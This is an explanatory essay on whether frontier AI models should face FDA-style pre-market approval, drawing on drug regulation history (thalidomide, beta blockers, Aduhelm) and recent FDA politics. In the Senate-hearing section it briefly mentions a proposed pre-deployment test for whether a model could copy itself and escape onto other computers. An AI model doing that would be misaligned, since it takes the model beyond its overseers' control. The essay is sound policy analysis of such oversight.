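# Should frontier AI models be approved like new drugs? The FDA analogy and where it breaks down

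## How a new drug is approved, and the proposal to treat AI models the same way

In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a federal agency, has examined the evidence and approved the drug. An official examination that must be completed before sales begin is called a pre-market review. Approval regulation is a system in which the law requires testing and lets the regulator reject the product. Since 2023, several researchers, senators and AI executives have proposed something similar for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Some want a licensing agency, while others want a national laboratory of experts that every such model would have to pass through before release.

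The FDA's role is narrower than the phrase "an FDA for AI" suggests. The company that wants to sell a drug, which the rules call the sponsor, ordinarily pays for the patient trials and runs them. The FDA, which does not develop drugs itself, decides what the results prove and can refuse approval.

### From the laboratory to the application

A pill meant to slow a chronic kidney disease, for example, would start in a laboratory. Researchers there either follow up a new insight into the disease or, as Biotility's *Drug Development Overview* describes, test many compounds in the hope that one does something useful. When a compound looks promising, the company gives it to animals, largely to learn how toxic it is and at what dose.

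The FDA's authority over a new drug begins well before the drug goes on sale. Before testing it in people, the sponsor must file an Investigational New Drug application containing the animal data, manufacturing information, study plans and any earlier human results. The agency has 30 days to review the application. It can impose a "clinical hold", which delays or stops the study, if volunteers would face unreasonable risk, the investigators lack qualifications, the materials for volunteers are misleading, or the application leaves out too much about the risks. Holds are rare, according to *Step 3*, the FDA's public guide to clinical research. More often, reviewers comment on the trial's design, and the sponsor can ignore the comments as long as the trial meets federal standards.

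Human trials then run in three phases. Phase 1 measures how much of the drug people can tolerate and identifies its immediate side effects. Phase 2 tests the drug in patients with the disease, collecting more safety data and early evidence of whether it works, though the groups are too small to establish that. Phase 3 is the large comparison meant to show a benefit, and because it is bigger and longer, it is also the most likely to reveal rarer side effects.

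Most drugs fail somewhere along this path. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* reports pass rates for 2014 to 2023 that differ a good deal from the undated ones in the FDA's guide:

| Stage | Participants | Usual length | Share that moves on, FDA | Share that moves on, Norstella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% | 47% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | 28% |
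| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% | 55% |
| Application | | | | 92% |

A program entering Phase 1 has about a 6.7 percent chance of ending in approval, based on multiplying Norstella's four rates (0.47 × 0.28 × 0.55 × 0.92). The FDA's older percentages give roughly the same result, so the two sources differ mainly on where drugs fail. The chance was 7.9 percent three years earlier, according to In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, which draws on the same dataset of 10,954 programs. A "program" in that dataset is one drug tried against one disease. A compound tested against three diseases counts three times, so the share of compounds approved for at least one use is probably higher than 6.7 percent.

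### What counts as proof

If the kidney pill gets through Phase 3, the sponsor must show "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, a requirement Congress added in 1962 after the thalidomide disaster. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance document, reprints the statutory definition. In short, the sponsor needs "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, with results that would let such experts conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug will do what its label claims under the conditions of use on that label. The sponsor therefore has to prove only a specific claim about a specific use.

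The most important requirement is that trials be "well-controlled", because patients can seem to benefit from a drug that doesn't work. Some kidney patients stabilize without treatment, some feel better because they believe they are on a new medicine, and hopeful doctors see improvement. To isolate the pill's effect, the sponsor typically assigns patients at random to the pill or a placebo, keeps both patients and doctors from knowing who got which, and fixes the outcome measure and statistical analysis in advance. The FDA prefers a clinical endpoint, an outcome that reflects how patients feel, function or survive, such as kidney failure. The alternative is a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that should predict such an outcome, such as the amount of protein in the urine. Through accelerated approval, the FDA can clear a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate that is only reasonably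 likely to predict benefit. In 2025 it cleared the kidney drug Vanrafia this way for reducing urinary protein.

For decades the FDA usually required two trials, and its guide for the public still tells developers to have data from two large controlled trials. But since 1997 the law has also allowed a single trial plus "confirmatory evidence". Prasad and Makary (2026) pointed this out in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, when they announced that one trial would become the norm. Martin Makary was then FDA commissioner, and Vinay Prasad headed the agency's center for biological products. Former senior FDA officials objected to how the two had developed and announced the policy, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*. The FDA issued the draft guidance in June 2026. It is not binding, but the law firm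 Arnold & Porter, in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), reads it as possibly shifting the burden onto the FDA to justify asking for a second trial.

Confirmatory evidence can come from trials of the same drug in a related disease, from approved drugs that work the same way, from early-phase data on the drug's mechanism, or from records of how untreated patients fare. The weaker this evidence is, the more persuasive the single trial has to be.

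A common threshold for a drug trial is a one-sided significance level of 0.025, at which a drug with no effect would pass by chance at most one time in 40. Two independent trials at that level would both pass such a drug about once in 1,600 times. How much protection a single trial gives depends on the share of tested drugs that don't work. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate drugs work, and trials detect a working drug 90 percent of the time. About 90 working drugs pass, along with about 22 that don't work (900 × 0.025), so one in five of the successes is false. If 500 of the 1,000 work, the false share drops below 3 percent. The FDA says in its draft that 0.025 in one trial may be too lax for a drug that had little chance of working to begin with, and that a result that misses 0.025 may be acceptable when other evidence is strong.

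The statute did not change in 2026. The agency's reading of it did, and that reading determines much of what "substantial" means in practice.

Reviewers also weigh a drug's effectiveness against its risks. As the FDA notes, all drugs have adverse effects, so calling a drug safe means judging that its benefits outweigh its risks when doctors use it as the label directs. Greater risk calls for a larger and more certain benefit. If the kidney pill badly injures the liver of one patient in a thousand, reviewers might approve it for keeping people off dialysis but reject it for relieving mild swelling.

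### The review and the refusal

The sponsor submits a New Drug Application containing all the studies from animals to Phase 3, the data, the proposed label and safety updates. FDA's *Step 4* outlines the agency's review. Staff first check that the application is complete and can refuse to file it if it is not. Then each specialist reviews a part of it, with the medical officer and the statistician on the clinical data and a pharmacologist on the animal studies. Inspectors travel to trial sites to look for fabricated, manipulated or withheld data. The reviewers also examine whether the factory can make the drug consistently. The Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* lists manufacturing as one of the agency's three major concerns. The others are the drug's safety and effectiveness, and its labeling. The team writes a recommendation,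 and a senior official decides whether to approve the drug.

If the evidence raises hard questions, the FDA may convene an advisory committee of outside experts and a patient representative. The committee meets in public and takes comments, but the FDA does not have to follow its advice.

Officially, the decision takes 6 to 10 months. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* estimates that in fiscal year 2025 the median time from receiving an application to approving it was 8.0 months for priority applications and 12.0 months for standard ones. Most of the extra time comes from a 60-day filing check that, for new molecules, takes place before the official review period starts. A pilot program that began in 2025 aims to reach decisions in one to two months for drugs that match national health priorities.

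The kidney pill's review can end in two ways. If the FDA approves the pill, the agency and the sponsor settle the wording of the label, which sets out what the drug is for and how to use it. If the FDA refuses, it sends a "complete response letter" giving its reasons. The sponsor can then supply more analysis, run another trial, appeal or give up. In 2025 the agency's drug center approved 46 novel drugs, those never before sold in the country, and sent 19 complete response letters concerning 18 novel drugs, according to FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026). The agency began publishing the letters in September of that year. Approvals have averaged about 47 a year since 2016, and FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) already listed 46 by October 9.

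Of the 46 drugs approved in 2025, 39 were approved in the first round of review. That 85 percent overstates applicants' success, because it leaves out drugs still waiting or abandoned. Preliminary figures for all applications filed in fiscal year 2024 show that the FDA had approved 76 percent of the priority ones and 68 percent of the standard ones in the first round. Outright refusal is still less common than approval. Much of the veto's effect presumably comes before review, because sponsors know roughly what the FDA will demand and drop most of their candidates years before applying.

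The FDA continues to supervise a drug after approving it. Trials of a few thousand people can miss a side effect that affects one patient in 20,000, so the FDA collects reports of harm once the drug is on sale, can require further studies (Phase 4), and can change the label or withdraw the drug. A new use or a significant manufacturing change requires another submission.

Company fees covered 77 percent of the $1.76 billion the FDA spent on reviewing human drugs in fiscal year 2025, work that took 5,153 staff-years, according to FDA's *Financial Report to Congress*. For fiscal year 2027, the fee for an application with clinical data is $4,600,753, due on submission, and the annual fee for each approved product is $416,857, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. Exemptions, mainly for rare-disease drugs and small companies filing for the first time, covered about two-fifths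 of applications in 2025.

The fees give the FDA little incentive to favor the sponsor in any single case. A sponsor owes the fee whether or not its drug is approved, the agency pools the receipts, and a statutory formula sets the total to raise each year, so one more approval mostly spreads the same total over one more product. But the agency does depend on the industry as a whole. Congress must renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA works out its review deadlines in talks that include the drug companies. The current authority lapses in September 2027.

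### How a frontier model is built and released

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, rather than a molecule. The parameters start out random. In pretraining, the developer runs trillions of words of text, computer code and other data through the model on thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. At each step, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. The resulting model encodes a great deal of information but is awkward to use, because it continues the user's text when the user wanted an answer.

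Further training turns the model into a product. The developer trains it on examples of good answers, then has it attempt tasks and rewards the better attempts. Human raters, another model, or an automatic check (such as whether code runs) may score the attempts. Much of the model's skill at long tasks comes from this stage, as does its tendency to refuse certain requests. Engineers largely find out what the model can do by trying it, because they don't specify its abilities one by one.

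Before an AI model is released, testers run capability evaluations, which push it to perform as well as it can, including on dangerous tasks such as breaking into computer systems or planning work with a pathogen. Other tests probe the safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that should stop the model from causing or assisting harm. The developer runs most of these tests itself and usually publishes a summary. Some developers also give government testers early access. The developer normally decides whether to release the model.

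An AI model's release is less of a single event than a drug's. The company's own staff often use a model for their work before any customer does, which is called internal deployment. The public usually uses a model through an app or through other companies' software that connects to it. The parameters stay on servers the developer controls, so the developer can restrict or withdraw the model. If the developer instead publishes the parameters, making the model "open-weight", anyone can download it and no one can recall the copies.

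Models also change after release. Developers retrain them, rewrite their standing instructions, tighten or loosen filters and connect them to new tools, sometimes under the same product name. Customers build their own software around them, which can enable a model to do things it did not do in the original tests. The kidney pill sold next year will be the same pill that was tested in the trial, but users of a commercial AI model have no assurance that it is still the version that was tested.

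### From a Senate hearing to a national laboratory

The comparison predates today's models. In *An FDA for Algorithms*, Andrew Tutt argued that complex drugs resemble black-box algorithms and that the FDA's century of crises held lessons for regulating such algorithms. The AI Now Institute, a research organization that has collected such proposals, dates the idea to 2017.

The proposal to approve AI models like drugs reached a wide audience on May 16, 2023, when a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on AI oversight. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI companies, asked for a safety review like the FDA's before any wide deployment, and for an agency that could also recall systems after deployment. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could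 take the license away. He also proposed audits by experts from outside both the company and the agency, and specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape onto other computers.

Later that year Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Democrat and a Republican who led the subcommittee, published a framework for legislation. It would require companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a license, they would have to maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The body's staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules to limit regulatory capture, in which a regulator drifts toward serving the industry it oversees.

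These proposals usually share a name, but they would license different things. Marcus wanted a review of the product. The senators' conditions apply to the developer, so a company with the right programs would qualify, and the one-page text doesn't spell out a test that a particular model could fail. Altman's plan had both elements. Only a review that can end in the refusal of a particular model resembles the one the kidney pill goes through.

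Connor Dunlop and Merlin Stein worked out the comparison in more detail in *Safe before sale*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Interviewed by Hendrix in *An FDA for AI?* (2023), Dunlop emphasized the burden of proof. A drug's sponsor must show that the drug is safe and effective, whereas the UK government's new AI institute had early access to models but had to find the dangers itself. Stein conceded that FDA-style review works best for risks that show up in clinical trials, and that the agency's closeness to industry raises doubts about its independence, especially in niche fields.

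Other critics, such as Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, reject the model altogether, calling licensing and pre-market approval a recipe for technological stagnation. The AI Now Institute saw some promise in making companies vet their systems before release, but warned of "check-box certification" that would draw attention away from the enforcement powers agencies already have. Whether an approval process would stop too much, as Thierer and Chilson argue, or too little, as AI Now warns, depends on who staffs it and what they can demand.

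Under the proposal for a national laboratory, the government would employ its own experts to examine every frontier model before it could go on sale, rather than have an office read the companies' files. This would give the state a larger role than the FDA has, because the laboratory would produce evidence as well as judge it. The comparison with drugs, previously made in hearings, has also reached the executive branch, where Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, made it in 2026.

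Any version of the proposal needs four things that drug approval already has. The first is a defined product, so that the public gets what the reviewers examined. For a drug, that is a molecule, a dose and a use. The second is a standard of evidence, some equivalent of "substantial evidence", and a way to weigh benefit against risk. The third is a reviewer independent enough to reach conclusions the companies dislike, even if, like the FDA, it is funded largely by fees from the companies it reviews. The fourth is that the reviewer has the power, in law and in practice, to refuse release even when the company, its customers and perhaps the White House want approval.

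## How the FDA's refusals and independence have held up: thalidomide, beta blockers and Aduhelm

In 1962, Congress gave the FDA its present power to refuse a drug, after one reviewer had used much weaker powers to keep thalidomide, a dangerous sleeping pill, off the market. Some critics have since said the agency delayed beta blockers, heart drugs that would have saved thousands of lives a year. Others say it was too lenient, above all when it approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm against the view of its own advisers.

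### Thalidomide and the 60-day clock

In September 1960, the William S. Merrell Company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative, under the name Kevadon. Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. She recalled in an FDA oral history interview that her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be an easy start.

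At that time a company had to show only that its drug was safe, and an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. About a dozen medical officers, some of them half-time, reviewed the applications. On the fifty-ninth day someone would check that any letter of concern had gone out. Kelsey understood that a drug had once been approved because the FDA missed the deadline. To object in time, a reviewer had to call the application incomplete and list what it lacked. When the company sent more material, a new 60 days began.

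Kelsey and two colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, found gaps in Merrell's file. The chemist, who read German, caught mistakes in the translated studies. The pharmacologist noticed that animals absorbed the drug poorly, so their tolerance of large doses might prove little about people. Kelsey objected to the human evidence, which was about thirty doctors' reports, many closer to testimonials than to studies.

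Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about a painful nerve condition in patients who had taken thalidomide for some time, and she asked Merrell for more proof of safety. In May she wrote that the company had apparently known of the nerve damage without disclosing it forthrightly. Its representative considered her letter slightly libelous. She also asked about pregnancy, because if a few months of the pill could injure an adult, nine months of exposure might injure a fetus, and Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy. The company offered a warning label but would not study the drug's use earlier in pregnancy.

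Merrell's staff kept calling. They told her that sedatives sold best at Christmas and that the company had already missed one season. In September 1961 the company brought in outside investigators who had worked with the drug and thought the FDA was being obstructive. They stopped criticizing the agency when the question of safety in pregnancy came up and they realized there were no data. On November 30 Merrell reported that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link to birth defects. The drug eventually harmed an estimated 10,000 or more children worldwide. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

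For more than a year, the FDA repeatedly found the thalidomide application incomplete, but it never formally rejected the drug. Kelsey, the reviewer, was surprised by the news from Germany of missing limbs. She later described her objections as largely theoretical, based on the lack of evidence that the drug was safe. American patients were lucky to have her as the reviewer, but they also benefited from a rule that required the company to prove the drug was safe.

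That rule covered sales but barely regulated testing. Merrell had given thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors and told some of them that approval was near and that they did not need to keep careful records. The FDA did not get the full list of doctors until April 1962, after Merrell had withdrawn its application. Inspectors then went from doctor to doctor collecting the pills. The agency learned of about 17 affected births in the United States, roughly half involving pills from abroad.

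A bill to strengthen the drug laws had been stuck in Congress for years. After the *Washington Post* reported Kelsey's story, it passed almost at once, and President Kennedy signed it on October 10, 1962, according to an FDA anniversary article. Under the new law, known as the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, companies could not sell a new drug until the FDA approved it, and they had to prove that the drug worked, not only that it was safe. The law also required patients' consent to take experimental drugs. Regulations issued in 1963 made companies send their evidence to the FDA before the first human trial.

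The FDA still has deadlines, but a drug no longer goes on the market automatically when the agency misses one. Anyone drafting a similar approval requirement for AI models also has to decide whether a model can be released when an overworked reviewer runs out of time.

### Beta blockers and the count of lives lost to delay

By the late 1970s, FDA reviews had become very slow. *More Regulation or Better Therapies?*, a 1979 article by Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, cites a government audit which found that the average application took 34 months to approve, against a statutory limit of six. Wardell had also compared the new drugs introduced in the United States and Britain since 1962 in nine areas of medicine. Three to four times as many were available only in Britain as only in the United States. Of the drugs that reached both countries, about twice as many arrived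 first in Britain as in the United States. The FDA approved no new drug for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973.

Some of these delays came from individual reviewers who, much like Kelsey, asked for more data. In 1969 Squibb wanted to test whether aspirin could prevent death in people who had already had a heart attack. According to Wardell, one FDA officer demanded more animal studies and all the world's literature on aspirin, until the company gave up. Five years later, the National Institutes of Health began a $16 million trial of the same question. Wardell expected a good result to show how much harm the delay had done. He had a good case, but in 1979 he could not know what the trial would find. The results, published in 1980, showed no reduction in deaths, although later trials established that aspirin helps such patients.

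The best-known example of the drug lag is the beta blocker, a type of drug that reduces adrenaline's effect on the heart. The FDA approved the first one, propranolol, in 1968, three years after Europe, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978, according to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay against licensing AI models. According to Econlib, an economics reference site, beta blockers reached Europe in 1967 and the United States in 1976. The dates may differ because the FDA approves drugs for particular uses, and a drug can be on sale for years before the agency approves its most important one. In 1981 the FDA approved another beta blocker, timolol, to prevent deaths after a heart attack. Econlib attributes the delay mainly to worries that long-term use might cause tumors, which led the FDA to order long animal studies.

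Critics often put the death toll at 10,000 a year. The figure comes from Wardell, who estimated that a single drug, practolol, would save at least 10,000 Americans a year if it were available for heart attack patients and "used optimally". FDA officials had said the country was fortunate to have avoided practolol, because it injured some of the people who took it. Its maker withdrew it from general use in Britain in the mid-1970s. Wardell accepted that it was toxic but thought the benefit was far larger.

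An estimate of this kind multiplies the number of patients by the fall in their risk of death, the share who would take the drug, and the years of delay. Suppose 400,000 people a year survive a heart attack, 10 percent of them die within the next year, and a drug would cut that to 7.5 percent. Treating everyone would save 10,000 lives a year. If doctors prescribed the drug to a quarter of the patients, it would save 2,500. If the true reduction were one percentage point, treating everyone would save 4,000 a year.

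Doctors were slow to prescribe beta blockers. Nearly two decades after the timolol approval, UCSF's *Wider use of beta-blockers after heart attacks could save thousands of lives* (2000) reported that researchers were still projecting thousands of lives saved if more heart attack patients received them. The size of the benefit has also changed. Science News' *Common heart treatment fails to help* describes a later comparison of nearly 22,000 people, matched so that they differed mainly in whether they took beta blockers, which found little or no difference in heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths. That study did not assign treatment at random, and care had improved a great deal since the 1970s, so it does not refute the older trials. But a benefit measured in one decade cannot be assumed to hold in another.

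Pandolfi's *The Invisible Graveyard* suggests that a three-year lag behind Britain may have led to about 30,000 American deaths, or 10,000 a year. But that lag was for propranolol in the 1960s, before trials had shown that any beta blocker prevented deaths after a heart attack. Doctors could not have saved those patients with a treatment they did not yet know about. There is a stronger case against the FDA for the delay from the mid-1970s, when such evidence was accumulating, to 1981. That delay plausibly led to thousands of deaths, though no one has a precise figure.

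Economists have also tried to measure the effects of the whole system. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, used data from before 1962 to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without that year's law. The actual number was less than half his prediction. He found little evidence that the law had mainly kept out ineffective drugs, and he estimated the net loss to consumers at 5 to 10 percent of their drug spending. However, drug introductions had begun to fall before 1962, and they fell in other countries too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, therefore compared the United States with Britain. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per research dollar fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. The remaining difference, roughly a factor of two, suggests causes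 particular to the United States, and the 1962 law is the obvious candidate.

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees, hire more reviewers with the money and commit to deadlines. Reviews became much faster, which let economists study the effects of speeding up approval. Philipson, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that quicker access was worth 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the harm at no more than about 56,000 years of life lost, based on the drugs submitted in those years that were later withdrawn for safety reasons. By these estimates, the benefit was at least 2.5 times the harm. But the benefit is an economic estimate, based largely on drug sales and converted into years of life, so a drug that sells well and does little for patients would add to it.

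The deadlines also changed how reviewers worked. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay, Moffitt and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals piled up just before the deadline and that drugs approved then were later withdrawn or given severe safety warnings more often. Adding staff to speed up review may therefore affect safety differently from setting deadlines, and the 1992 law did both at once.

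All of these estimates miss some of what strict review does. They cannot count the harmful drugs that companies drop early because they expect a refusal, or the value to doctors of trials that no company would otherwise have run. They also omit the benefit to the United States of waiting while other countries find the side effects, which is how it learned about thalidomide. Estimates of deaths from delay also assume that the drug works, which is often the question under review. For example, in May 2026 the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* repeated a claim that Replimune's melanoma drug could save 2,500 lives a year. The FDA had turned that drug down because it doubted that the trial could show how well the drug worked.

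### Aduhelm: approval against the advisers' vote

In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, later sold as Aduhelm, an antibody that clears amyloid plaque from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. An independent committee had calculated that the trials were unlikely to succeed. Biogen then reanalyzed the data and argued that one of the trials had shown a benefit. In June the FDA agreed to examine the data jointly with the company.

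Staff of the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees spent 18 months investigating the FDA's dealings with Biogen, and published their findings in *The High Price of Aduhelm’s Approval* (2022). FDA and Biogen staff had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in a year. There is no official record of what was discussed in 66 of them, and the FDA could not establish the total. In September 2019 an FDA statistician concluded that the data fell short of substantial evidence. After the statisticians raised their concerns, they were no longer invited to the joint working group.

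The FDA's outside advisers met on November 6, 2020. The company and the agency normally write separate briefing documents for such a meeting, but this time they wrote one together, a format the FDA had used only nine times, always for cancer drugs. The statisticians, who disagreed with much of it, received the draft two or three days before their comments were due. At one point FDA staff asked Biogen to move an agency-written paragraph into the company's section. None of the 11 advisers supported approval. On the central question, whether the one favorable trial could count as the main evidence that the drug worked, ten voted no and one was uncertain.

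In April 2021 an internal FDA council also reacted unfavorably to ordinary approval. Within three weeks the agency told Biogen that it would instead consider accelerated approval based on the drug's effect on plaque, an option it had never put to the advisers. On June 7 it approved Aduhelm for Alzheimer's patients in general, although the trials had included only people in the early stages. It gave Biogen until August 2029 to finish a trial testing whether the drug benefited patients. Three advisers resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard, who called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history".

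FDA officials maintained that they had acted appropriately, according to Roll Call's *House report questions FDA's approval of Alzheimer's drug* (2022). The agency's internal review had concluded that the lack of Alzheimer's treatments justified the close contact with Biogen, but that the joint briefing document was a mistake given the disagreement among FDA staff. The committees' staff, working for Democratic chairs, documented no bribe or order from above. Their findings fit a simpler explanation: the head of the FDA's neuroscience office thought one of the trials might be "a home run", and his staff spent a year helping the company make the best case from the data before they had to judge it.

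Other institutions limited the drug's use. Several hospitals and insurers declined to provide or pay for it, and in 2022 Medicare, the public insurance program that covers most Alzheimer's patients, restricted payment to people in approved studies. Biogen had priced Aduhelm at $56,000 a year and imagined peak sales of $18 billion, but it sold $3 million worth in 2021. In January 2024 the company announced it would give up the drug and end the confirmatory trial. It said it wanted to put the money into other Alzheimer's treatments and that the decision was not about safety or effectiveness.

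The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes doctors and insurers as a second line of defense, which AI so far largely lacks. A doctor has to prescribe a drug, and someone other than the patient usually has to pay for it. Anyone with an internet connection can start using a new AI model the day it is released.

### The president, the companies and the staff

The FDA is part of the Department of Health and Human Services. The Senate confirms its commissioner, but the president can dismiss the commissioner at any time without giving a reason. Career scientists make most drug decisions. By custom, political appointees don't interfere, but no law prevents them from overruling the scientists.

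Industry has a different kind of influence. Company fees pay for most drug review, and the FDA must regularly show those companies its budget. The AI Now Institute points out that this gives them leverage. FDA staff also leave for industry jobs. Kelsey already saw this in 1960 and thought it natural, because the two jobs require the same skills.

Political pressure on the FDA became unusually open in 2025 and 2026. In February 2026 Vinay Prasad, the agency's vaccine chief, refused to consider an application for Moderna's new flu vaccine. The agency reversed itself after the company promised a formal challenge and called on the White House to intervene, according to Perrone (2026), in *FDA Commissioner Dr. Marty Makary announced his resignation after a rocky year*. Perrone does not establish whether the White House ordered the reversal or the threat of a challenge was enough to cause it. It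 is also unclear whether the refusal or the reversal was the political decision, since Prasad had repeatedly overruled the agency's vaccine staff on Covid shots.

The other case involved drugs for rare diseases and cancer. Jewett (2026), in *F.D.A. Commissioner Marty Makary Resigns After Weeks of Pressure*, reports that Prasad and his counterpart in the drug center turned down several of them, citing weak evidence, and that biotech executives and investors complained to the White House. Prasad had already resigned under pressure once, in summer 2025, partly over a crackdown on a company whose product was tied to several patient deaths. He came back and left again in April 2026. Commissioner Makary resigned in May, and people familiar with the matter told Jewett that the final issue was his refusal to authorize fruit-flavored e-cigarettes, which the administration wanted.

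The FDA's decisions changed soon afterwards. In June uniQure announced that it would seek approval for a gene therapy for Huntington's disease, which Bell (2026), in *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA*, calls another U-turn following the two departures. The FDA also allowed Regenxbio to resubmit a gene therapy it had rejected, one of a backlog of rejections that appeared to contradict earlier agreements with drugmakers (Gardner, 2026, *Regenxbio to resubmit gene therapy as FDA backtracks on another drug rejection*). In August it approved Replimune's melanoma drug after rejecting it twice (Gardner, 2026, *Replimune rebounds to win FDA approval of melanoma drug*).

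Some of the rejections may well have been mistakes. Carey reports in *Replimune’s RP-1 for melanoma wins over FDA adcom* that outside advisers had voted 10 to 3 that Replimune's results were evaluable and clinically meaningful. The advisers favored a drug that FDA scientists doubted, the reverse of what happened with Aduhelm. But companies that had lost on the evidence could lobby the officials who hire and fire the commissioner, and several of them got a different answer once the leadership had changed.

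In November, Makary accused the White House of giving in to industry lobbyists, according to Raw Story's *Ex-Trump health official breaks from admin to go public with corruption claims* (2026). He had been forced out and had reason to be bitter, but his complaint fits the sequence of events. President Trump had nominated one of his own White House aides, Heidi Overton, to replace him. *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the administration dropped her nomination in November after she lost support in the Senate over her views on vaccines, abortion drugs and flavored vapes. The Senate's power to reject nominees gave the agency some protection in this case, but it does not stop a president from removing a commissioner.

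### Visible mistakes, invisible mistakes and reputation

If the FDA approves a harmful drug, the victims can be identified, and journalists and members of Congress will ask who signed the approval. Deaths from holding back a good drug are harder to notice, because the patients die of the disease they already had and their families usually never learn that a treatment was waiting. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* asks of every approval announcement: if this drug will start saving lives tomorrow, how many people died yesterday? Alexander Schmidt, FDA commissioner in the 1970s, said he could not find one case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency's failure to approve a drug. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore ask for another study.

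But the harm from delay is sometimes visible. In 1988 more than 1,000 AIDS patients and activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand experimental treatments. Alzheimer's patients also have organized advocates, and companies whose drugs the FDA rejects have investors, lobbyists and friendly editorial pages. An ineffective drug can do harm almost unnoticed, because a patient who declines on Aduhelm looks much like one who declines without it. These pressures should make reviewers most cautious when side effects are dramatic and the patients who would benefit are scattered, and most lenient when patients are desperate and organized and the likely mistake is approving a drug that does nothing.

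Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, argued in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the FDA's strength comes less from its legal powers than from what its audiences believe about it. Those audiences, which include doctors, scientists, patients, companies, courts and Congress, judge the agency on its technical skill, its results, whether it protects people and whether it follows fair procedures. Kelsey's refusal gave the agency a reputation for competence and courage that its officials drew on for decades. Politicians hesitated to attack it, and companies rarely defied it.

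On this account, officials guard that reputation because their influence depends on it. An approval is hard to take back without admitting a mistake, so they wait for more evidence when a mistake would be embarrassing. They move faster when an audience they care about is watching the delay. Carpenter (2002), in *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval*, found quicker approvals for diseases with well-funded patient groups and more press coverage. Large companies may likewise get faster decisions because the FDA knows their work, a pattern that can be mistaken for capture by industry.

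This discipline also applies to companies. Carpenter (2024) notes in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a drug company earns most of its money from its newest products and will need the FDA's approval repeatedly. A company that misleads a reviewer about one drug therefore puts its later applications at risk.

Reputation did not prevent the Aduhelm approval, because the FDA's audiences wanted different things. Many patients and their advocates wanted a treatment, while the statisticians and outside advisers wanted proof that it worked. The agency's leaders satisfied the first group and lost standing with the second. Officials who don't expect to stay also have little reason to protect a reputation that took sixty years to build. By the time Makary resigned, nearly all of the FDA's senior career officials had left or been forced out, and six people had run the drug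 center within a year. A new reviewer of AI models would have no such reputation to protect, so its independence would depend much more on the laws governing its budget and who could fire its head.

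## Which conditions for drug-style approval frontier models meet

The FDA can run its approval system partly because drugs are convenient to regulate. Each one is a distinct substance, the agency knows who makes it, researchers can count most of its side effects in trials, and companies can hardly sell it in secret. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studied the FDA's reputation, and Carson Ezell asked whether frontier models have these properties too. They concluded that the conditions may not exist yet for AI, but that policy or changes in the industry could create them.

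They argue that in approval regulation, the required tests and the power to refuse approval strengthen each other. A regulator can dictate how companies test because they need its permission, and companies test more than they otherwise would because the regulator's standard is higher than their own. A rule that requires only tests or reports doesn't put this pressure on companies. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers of the largest models to report certain test results but gave no official the power to stop a release.

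### A product with clear edges

For a drug, the regulated product is the molecule. The law helps define it by requiring companies to register a compound before testing it in people, and patents give them another reason to describe it exactly. Every patient takes the same substance, so the FDA can pool results from thousands of patients.

A frontier model is harder to define as a distinct product, because it keeps changing after release. Developers and customers can fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples) or build new software around it, so the regulator has to decide when a modified model counts as a new product. It also has to decide whether a newly trained model counts as new if it is nearly identical to one already examined. Until someone settles these questions, even a good incident report is hard to use, since nobody can be sure which other versions it applies to.

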